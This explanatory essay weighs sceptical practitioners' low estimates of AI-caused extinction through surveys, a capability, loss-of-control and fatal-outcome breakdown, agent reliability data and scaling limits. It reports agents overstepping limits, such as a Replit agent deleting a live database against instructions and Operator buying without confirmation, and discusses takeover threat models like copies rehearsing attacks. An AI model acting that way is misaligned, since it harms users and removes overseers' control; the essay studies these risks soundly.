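Skipped questions are a smaller problem in the 2023 survey behind the familiar 5% median. Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents finished it, up from 73% in 2022, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most skipped question, about when AI could replace AI researchers, got answers from 90%. AI Impacts also considered a worst case, in which the least worried 5% dropped out before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question on extinction.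 The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%.

Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. They are very unlikely to have all held that view, because people who left without answering saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

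Far more people, about 15,000, never opened the survey. If 48% of all non-respondents would have said 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents, the overall median would fall just below 5%. For it to fall to 1%, more than half of the non-respondents would have to say 1% or less, compared with probably about a quarter of respondents. Such strong self-selection would be hard to explain, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but nobody has measured what the non-respondents think. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons, and 12 replied. Two were partly trying to prevent effects they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI progress and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

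Self-selection can be very strong when people know the subject in advance. Before a Harvard event on AI existential risk, researchers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60%. Self-selection explains only part of the gap between this and the AI Impacts result, because the audience were not AI researchers, the wording was slightly different and two years had passed between the surveys.

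The survey's most important gap for judging practitioners is its coverage of industry. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The industry researchers who did answer gave the same median as academics, 5%, which doesn't support Ng's picture of a quiet, reassured majority. But the survey invited only people who had published at leading academic venues, so it left out engineers who build products and never write papers.

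## Does a low estimate rest on weak AI or on controllable AI?

One engineer may put the chance of extinction at 0.5% because they doubt AI will become capable enough to cause it, while another may give the same figure because they expect even very capable AI to be controllable. The same news could overturn one estimate and leave the other unchanged, so it matters which reason someone relies on.

### Three factors

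It helps to write the estimate as a product of three probabilities:

extinction estimate = capability × loss of control × fatal outcome

Capability is the chance that AI able to overpower humanity exists by 2100. Loss of control is the chance that people lose control of such AI, if it exists. Fatal outcome is the chance that losing control leads to human extinction.

In a well-known precedent for this method, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities, 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first two, which together come to 52%, are about whether people will be able to build very capable AI and have strong reasons to do so. The next three, which together come to about 10%, are about whether such systems seek power against their makers' wishes and succeed in disempowering humanity.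 Carlsmith's total is therefore low mainly because he thought people would probably keep control. He called the numbers subjective and unstable, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Of two hypothetical practitioners, A doubts that AI able to overpower humanity will exist, and B trusts engineers to control such AI.

| | Capability | Loss of control | Fatal outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
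| A at first | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| A, after accepting that such AI is likely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| B at first | 0.8 | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| B, after losing confidence in control | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10% |

The news that raises A's estimate to 20% would barely change B's, because B already believed it. Even if B became certain that powerful AI would exist, B's estimate would only reach 0.625%. The news that alarms B would also have little effect on A. Even if A became certain that people would lose control of such AI, A's estimate would only reach 1%.

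In practice the factors are linked. If powerful AI arrives much sooner than A expected, engineers will have had less time to learn how to control it, so A should probably also raise the loss-of-control figure and end up above 20%. The product also leaves out the chance that people use weaker AI to cause extinction, for instance by designing a disease.

A low estimate can also come from a low fatal-outcome factor. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.025 also gives 0.5%, but it implies a one in five chance that people will lose control of AI able to overpower them. Marcus's main objection, that nobody has explained how a hostile machine would kill every human, concerns this last factor. The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* calls such doubters "How-skeptics" and lists "Why-skeptics" separately.

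### Which factor each practitioner relies on

None of the practitioners has filled in these three figures, so their arguments are the only guide.

Jordan's low estimate rests on limits to AI's capability, because he rejects the steps that would lead to superintelligence. He has objected to the field's vocabulary since at least 2019, when he published two articles warning against the term "artificial intelligence", and he told Cerf that people moved on to "AGI" and then "superintelligence" because "AI" was no longer enough for them. He may be right about the words, but that doesn't show extinction is unlikely, since a machine could overpower people whatever anyone called it.

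Brooks also relied on capability in his 2014 essay, and Mitchell does so more tentatively in her doubts about language models. Comments by Chollet, Karpathy and Lambert on the speed of progress address the capability factor but not the other two. Richards and Lajoie, academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with AI's dangers today. Their argument is much weaker if that future is not distant.

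Ng's low estimate rests mainly on AI being controllable. His calculation for the Senate forum starts with a leading AI system going rogue, and he did not lower the result for the chance that very powerful AI is never built. His last step, in which the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, does depend partly on capability. Faster progress alone should therefore not worry him much, but evidence that AI systems hide their intentions should.

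Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place. In 2025 they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and AI soon becomes superintelligent, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. The essay defines strong AGI, roughly, as AI that can do virtually everything humans do at least as well as the best humans, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view of AI as a normal technology has failed. They do not expect this, because they think progress will be slowed by the need for a great deal of real-world feedback. Their view of the next decade therefore rests on AI staying weaker than strong AGI. Their opponents agree that the main dispute is over capability. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027*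 side expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on control, though not on alignment. Both sides of the joint essay agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will help, whereas *AI 2027* expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If strong AGI arrives slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the result too far off to foresee. They therefore give no loss-of-control factor for strong AGI, the one kind of AI that factor is supposed to describe.

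LeCun gives both reasons, that current AI is weak and that it can be controlled. In July he called large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul in October he said they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). On the same day he said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers (박). He had also told Forlini that the summer's agent incidents, which he blames on bad sandboxes, were "totally preventable".

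### Holding both reasons

It is coherent to believe both that such AI probably won't exist and that we can probably control it if it does. Together, these beliefs justify a much lower estimate than either does alone. Combining A's figure for capability with B's figure for loss of control gives 0.02 × 0.0125 × 0.5, or about one in 8,000.

But each figure must be justified separately, and the loss-of-control figure has to describe AI that could overpower humanity. People can easily switch off a present-day chatbot partly because it is weak. Someone who cites this as evidence that powerful AI will also be easy to control is counting the same weakness twice. Evidence of unreliability can even lower one figure while raising the other. An agent that often misreads its instructions would be less able to overpower humanity, but it is also harder to control than one that follows them.

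LeCun's own work could undermine one of his two reasons for a low estimate, that current AI is weak. AMI Labs is developing world models, the new kind of AI he called for in Seoul, and if it succeeds, his estimate will depend much more on control. Developers' ability to fine-tune a language model is weak evidence that they could control a system that plans.

LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. This fits his explanation of the incidents, but it makes his optimism about control harder to defend, because the loss-of-control factor is the chance that people do lose control, including through accidents that better engineers would have prevented.

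Another warning sign is an estimate that stays the same when the reasons for it change. Suppose A comes to accept that powerful AI is likely but still says 0.5%. A must then have cut the loss-of-control figure from 0.5 to 0.0125 at the same time, and would need good news about control to explain the cut. This is worth checking in anyone who has changed their view of AI's abilities since reasoning models appeared.

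*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) divides the sceptic's options further, into four ways humanity could survive. The science could prove too hard, the world could ban the research, powerful AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy people, or people could reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Giving each a 90% chance of working, even after the others have failed, puts the chance of destruction at one in 10,000, while giving each 50% puts it at about 6%. These totals cover a few thousand years and include near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so they are not comparable with an estimate of extinction by 2100.

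Cappelen and his co-authors, who are philosophers, want sceptics to bear the burden of proof by explaining how humanity would survive. This reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's rule and is no better for estimating a probability. Cappelen's list of ways humanity could survive shows that the capability factor can be low for a political reason, because governments might ban the research. A sceptic who opposes any slowdown, as LeCun does, can hardly count on such a ban.

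### What a group of sceptics relied on

No one has asked the sceptical practitioners for these separate figures, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of mostly non-practitioners for similar ones. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results for 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts, so the study shows how careful generalists reason and is only indirect evidence about engineers. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a knowledge of AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

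Over eight weeks, each participant had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that by 2100 there would be extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years started at 0.10% and barely moved, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding cannot explain much of the gap.

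The sceptics' capability factor was high for AI that beats people at most desk work but low for AI that could overpower humanity. Their median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90%, against 88% for the concerned group. But when the institute asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Three sceptics said never. The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought that training data might run out, and they gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI without deploying it widely, against the concerned group's 4%.

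The institute also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Severe harm covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of severe harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Over the whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

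The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because they are medians of separate answers, which need not sum to the total. The gap between the groups is 27 percentage points before 2100 and only 10 over the thousand years, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

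Timing does not fully explain the sceptics' low estimates, because they also thought severe harm was very unlikely to become fatal to nearly everyone. They gave a 7.6% chance of severe harm before 2100 and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe, a difference of more than sixtyfold, while the concerned group gave 35% and 20%. Many sceptics thought that killing all humans in a short time would be very hard.

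The sceptics also doubted that AI would aim to cause human extinction. The median sceptic put the chance that AI intentionally does so by 2100 at 0.02%, and the median concerned participant put it at 12%, 600 times as high. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the figures were 0.03% and 0.5%, a ratio of about 17. The sceptics argued that only a small share of an AI's possible goals would involve wiping out humanity, and that AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values. The concerned participants replied that an AI with almost any goal might see humans as competitors for resources, or kill them as a side effect.

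Because these sceptics relied on several factors at once, they would have changed their estimates much less than practitioner A. The institute asked how they would react if evaluators found by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

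The two groups also differed in how they would react to good news. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change. This is because the sceptics had never assumed that anyone needed such a solution, and they gave theoretical arguments little weight in either direction.

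## Does the brittleness of deployed systems make catastrophe unlikely?

Engineers who run AI systems have often watched a model do well in tests and badly in use. Many capability sceptics draw on this experience. LeCun and Mitchell stress that current models cope poorly with situations that were not in their training. If learned systems break whenever conditions change, an AI that tried to overpower humanity would presumably break too.

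### How deployed models fail

When an X-ray model fails after a hospital buys a new scanner, the cause is distribution shift. Other models learn the wrong thing from the start, because training rewards any clue that predicts the right answer, relevant or not. If most photographs of cows show grass, a model may learn to detect grass instead of cows, and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Engineers call this shortcut learning. Ordinary testing often misses it, because the test photographs usually come from the same collection and contain the same clue.

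The long tail of rare situations causes trouble even when the model has learned the right thing. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and each turns up in one case out of 10,000. About one case in ten will then contain something odd, but a training set of 10,000 examples will hold only about one example of each kind. Collecting more data helps slowly, because most of the new examples are ordinary. Self-driving cars are the best-known example of this problem.

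### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It kills many hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a simple statistical formula that calculated a risk score from a patient's records every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders had tested it properly.

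A University of Michigan team published such a test in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

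At the alert threshold the team used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the alarms were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it caught only 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

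Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so it could predict sepsis from signs that a doctor already suspected it. The Michigan team excluded scores from after clinicians had stepped in, so this shortcut couldn't help the model. Epic disputed the study, and Singh said the company's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. A later comparison of several hospitals also found distribution shift, with the model doing worse where patients had more sepsis, more cancer or more conditions at once.

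Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed the earlier problems of method and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after the switch. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, and staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case they caught in the 12 hours before it began. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a score of 0.86 when they counted each patient's highest prediction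 and only 0.62 when they counted every prediction. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Engineers fixed much of the problem in about four years, but they had to find it first, and the developer's own tests had not revealed it. A small formula that cannot plan or act is poor evidence about what a large agent could do, but it is better evidence about how far to trust a developer's benchmark.

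### Errors that compound

Agents have an extra problem, because a mistake at one step can spoil everything that follows. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
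| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step job only about 12% of the time, even though it may look impressive in a demonstration. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 1%, lets the agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, so gains in reliability that look modest can make much longer jobs feasible.

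This arithmetic is weak because it assumes that one failure ruins the task. Programmers read error messages and correct their typing errors, and agents now do the same. Agents can also decide each step by majority vote. If three independent attempts at a step are each right 99% of the time, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds 74% of the time instead of almost never. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested voting on a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Language models voted on each move and made more than a million moves without a wrong one. However, the puzzle's rules are simple and never change, and a wrong vote does no harm unless it leads to a wrong move.

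### How reliable are today's agents?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from the Princeton group that Narayanan leads, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were.

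Their 12 metrics include outcome consistency, which for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most agents coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the same request. Newer models were better at judging their overall accuracy and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Narayanan said in his conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that accuracy rose sharply over roughly two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

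This is compatible with agents failing much less often than they did two years ago, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score for consistency, while a better model that solves it three times out of five scores much lower, although it is more useful. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but reply that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks. They also note that they used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each.

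METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to the length of plan an agent can carry out. Its time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an agent completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that the record had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports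 that when METR updated the measure in November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is 600 times GPT-4's horizon.

A 50% success rate is much too low for a plan that has to work, and researchers know far less about how agents perform at higher rates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing per minute of human work. If so, an agent that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. This implies that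 agents are better at very long tasks than he had thought and worse at short ones. With the curve he now prefers, the 99% horizon falls from 35 minutes to about two. Another curve fits the data about as well and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord calls such estimates deeply uncertain.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent's failure rate rises or falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The hard ones produce most of the early failures, so the average failure rate seems to fall with length even if it is constant or rising within every task. Comparing repeated runs of the same task can separate this effect from a real fall. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's older data suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, but they depend on assumptions that cannot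 be verified from the data, and the newer data give no clear answer.

### From brittleness to safety

The practitioners argue, roughly, that defeating humanity would be an extremely long task with many irreversible steps, carried out in conditions unlike any training data and against people who fight back. Learned systems fail in such conditions, they say, so an attempt would fail early and people would notice. The arithmetic supports this for weak agents. If 1,000 steps all have to work and an agent is 99% reliable at each, its chance of success is about one in 23,000.

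Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental support in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into bias (the same wrong answer every time) and variance (answers that scatter). A system consistently pursuing a wrong goal would show bias. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models also tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a bad goal steadily.

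However, their measure is a share of the errors, and the larger models made fewer errors overall. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models had trained on basically the intended goals. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers specified the training goal badly. Their experiments are therefore reassuring about random misbehaviour but provide little evidence about a model that has learned the wrong goal.

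The argument from compounding errors would also rule out long human projects. Yet people, who are unreliable too, have finished projects with far more than 1,000 steps, such as the Moon landings, by checking one another's work and repairing mistakes. The rate of unrepaired errors limits a long plan, and METR attributed much of the growth in time horizons to agents getting better at repairing their mistakes.

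### Brittleness has been falling

A 600-fold increase in the time horizon since GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with the view that brittleness is a fixed property of learned systems. Practitioners can reply that METR's benchmark overstates the models' abilities, because its tasks are tidy and mostly have checkable answers. Good evidence supports this reply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those in real use at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

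A 33-fold gap is large, but it is only about five doublings. If real-world horizons doubled as fast as METR's, they would grow 33-fold in about 18 months. Naam reports that they are growing much more slowly and that the gap is widening, so this would take longer, but nobody has shown that the growth will stop. Brittleness is therefore a much better reason for a low extinction estimate by 2030 than for one by 2100.

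Open-ended work is a harder test for AI models. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. A campaign against humanity would involve a great deal of such judgement, which developers cannot easily train for because success is hard to define and slow to confirm. These results are the practitioners' strongest current evidence, though they concern the models of 2026.

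### Copies can try again

Software is easy to copy, and only one attempt has to succeed to cause a catastrophe. If a 20-step plan works 12% of the time, 20 independent attempts give a better than 90% chance that at least one works. Even a plan with a one in 1,000 chance of working has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

Practitioners can object to both parts of this calculation. Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, because the copies share the same weaknesses. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once will therefore often fail it again. After a clumsy attack, people would also investigate, switch systems off and tighten security, so a second attempt would be harder. Hägele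 and colleagues make the related point that voting among several attempts is impractical when agents act in the world, because they usually cannot reset it.

These replies are stronger for steps an agent must take in the open, such as moving money or seizing a building, than for work it can rehearse in private. An agent can test an attack thousands of times on its own copy of a program before using it once on the real target. The July break-in at Hugging Face also showed that hundreds of agents can take part in an attack their operators never intended. How quickly people notice failed attempts, which is a question about control, therefore matters as much as how often the attempts fail.

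### A brittle system can do harm with the power people give it

People also give AI power, whereas the argument so far assumes that AI has to win it by its own efforts. Hundreds of hospitals let the sepsis model raise alarms before any independent test had shown that it worked. Rabanser and colleagues report that an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither failure required a long plan, because the agent already had access and one bad step was enough.

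Narayanan would withhold the authority from agents. For now, he says, an agent can have only two of three properties: general-purpose, high-stakes and automated. This is sensible advice, but nothing forces companies to follow it, and he says many rushed to automate business processes and are now discovering the consequences. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

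Accidents of this kind are a better reason to expect large disasters than to expect extinction. A faulty agent in charge of a power grid could kill many people, but an unplanned failure would have to involve something like nuclear weapons or a pathogen to threaten everyone. Even then, the harm would be limited to the consequences of the accident, because a malfunctioning system would not go on to seek out and kill the survivors.

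### Strong in one dangerous field

AI's abilities are uneven, so it is risky to infer weakness in one area from weakness in another. Narayanan says that AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at other tasks, which is why it has advanced so fast in coding and mathematics. Hacking is mostly checkable, because a computer can check whether an attack got in. A model could therefore be very good at hacking and very bad at designing a useful evaluation.

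The practitioners reply that a plan is no more likely to succeed than its weakest necessary step. Suppose a plan needs ten skills, and an agent has a 99% chance of success with each of nine and a 10% chance with the last. The plan works about 9% of the time, and perfecting the other nine skills would raise that only to 10%.

But this holds only if the agent must do everything itself. If a person supplies the missing skill, the chance in this example rises to about 90%. That person might be a paid helper who does not know the purpose, or a terrorist who does. If it is a terrorist, the AI needs no goal of its own. Jaggedness therefore protects better against an AI acting alone than against people who use one.

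## Will limits on data and scaling stop AI short of dangerous ability?

Models became less brittle as developers trained them on more text, with more computation and better methods. Many capability sceptics expect this approach to stop working before AI can overpower anyone, either because the text will run out or because a machine cannot learn enough about the world from text.

### What the scaling claim predicts

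Developers judge a base model, meaning one that has trained on text but had no further training, by its loss. This measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability. The tester looks up the probability *p* it gave to "chocolate", does the same for every other token in the test text, and averages the results:

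loss = average of −ln(*p*)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, because e^(−0.91) is 0.40.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found a regular pattern. Loss on unseen text falls as a power law in computation, data and parameters, as the programming podcast CoRecursive summarises it. For computation their fit was roughly:

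loss ∝ (computation)^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%. This regularity lets a company forecast a model's loss before training it. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computation, so the scaling claim already includes steeply diminishing returns. The dispute is over how much a small fall in loss matters.

The scaling formula predicts a model's loss, not its abilities, so it cannot settle whether AI will stop short of dangerous ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI extinction for two decades, remarked in November 2026 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). His remark counts against confident sceptics as well as confident enthusiasts.

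### Will the text run out?

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 9 billion tokens. According to Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, developers now think in terms of hundreds of trillions of tokens. Nobody is producing another internet's worth of text, and repeating the existing text helps only up to a point. If developers keep only the best pages and train on them dozens of times, the model ends up worse than one trained on a larger, lower-quality collection.

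Patel and Han also measured how much improvements in data had contributed. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of these, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models trained on the 2025 data needed a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score as models trained on the 2019 data. Better recipes cut the computation by a factor of only 3.7.

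So developers got much more out of text by finding and selecting it better, which makes a fixed stock of text a less rigid limit than it sounds. But sceptics can reasonably argue that if better data drove most of these gains, and cleaning the same collection again can add only so much, this source of progress will run out. Synthetic data, which models write to train other models, might replace it. Patel and Han did not test this, though they see no particular reason to think it will fail. They also warn that large models may gain less from careful selection, because they have the capacity to learn from almost all the text.

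### LeCun's four-year-old

Another reason for doubt is that models need far more examples than people do. A four-year-old has heard perhaps 30 million words. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed about 7.5 trillion words, some 250,000 times as many, and still makes mistakes a child would not.

LeCun's best-known comparison counts the child's eyesight too. He first gave it in early 2024 and used different figures in later talks:

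| | Early 2024 | Later talks |
|---|---|---|
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Signal through both optic nerves, per second | 20 million bytes | 2 million bytes |
| Child's total | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Model's training text | 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes, or 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's total divided by model's | about 58 | about 1.3 |

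The child's lead almost disappears in the later version, mostly because LeCun lowered his assumption about each of the 2 million nerve fibres from 10 bytes a second to 1. In both versions he concludes that a young child takes in at least as much data as the largest models, that nearly all of it is about the physical world, and that text can't replace it.

The usual objection is that the number of bytes in a signal doesn't show how much anyone can learn from it. On the 2024 figures, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns almost nothing. Text is far denser because people write it to communicate. Children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason. That weakens the case for vision in particular, though blind children still touch things, move around and hear, which a language model does not.

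LeCun's comparison also undercuts the complaint that machines need far more examples than people do. A language model has had vastly more practice than a child if we count words, but no more if we count bytes, so his numbers can't show that machines are wasteful learners. He has pointed out that 16,000 hours of video is roughly what people upload to YouTube in half an hour, so there is plenty of video to learn from. He thinks companies are using the wrong kind of system to learn from it. This is a reason to expect language models to fall short, but a much weaker reason to expect all AI to fall short by 2100, especially since LeCun has founded a company to build the alternative.

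### What the AAAI survey asked

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) to show that most of the field shares these doubts. The survey accompanied a report by 24 senior researchers that AAAI (2025) published in March. According to the report, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students.

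The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. OpenAI released its first reasoning model while the panel was working, and some respondents may have counted that kind of training as a current approach while others considered it new.

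Even a precise version of this question would not produce an extinction estimate. The finding has no date, concerns only one route to general intelligence, and leaves out whether people could control the result. Suppose a respondent thinks scaling has a 20% chance of producing AI able to overpower humanity by 2100, which counts as "unlikely", and that other methods have a 50% chance if scaling fails. The total chance of such AI by 2100 is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. With a 50% chance that people lose control of it and a 50% chance that this causes extinction, the extinction estimate is 15%.

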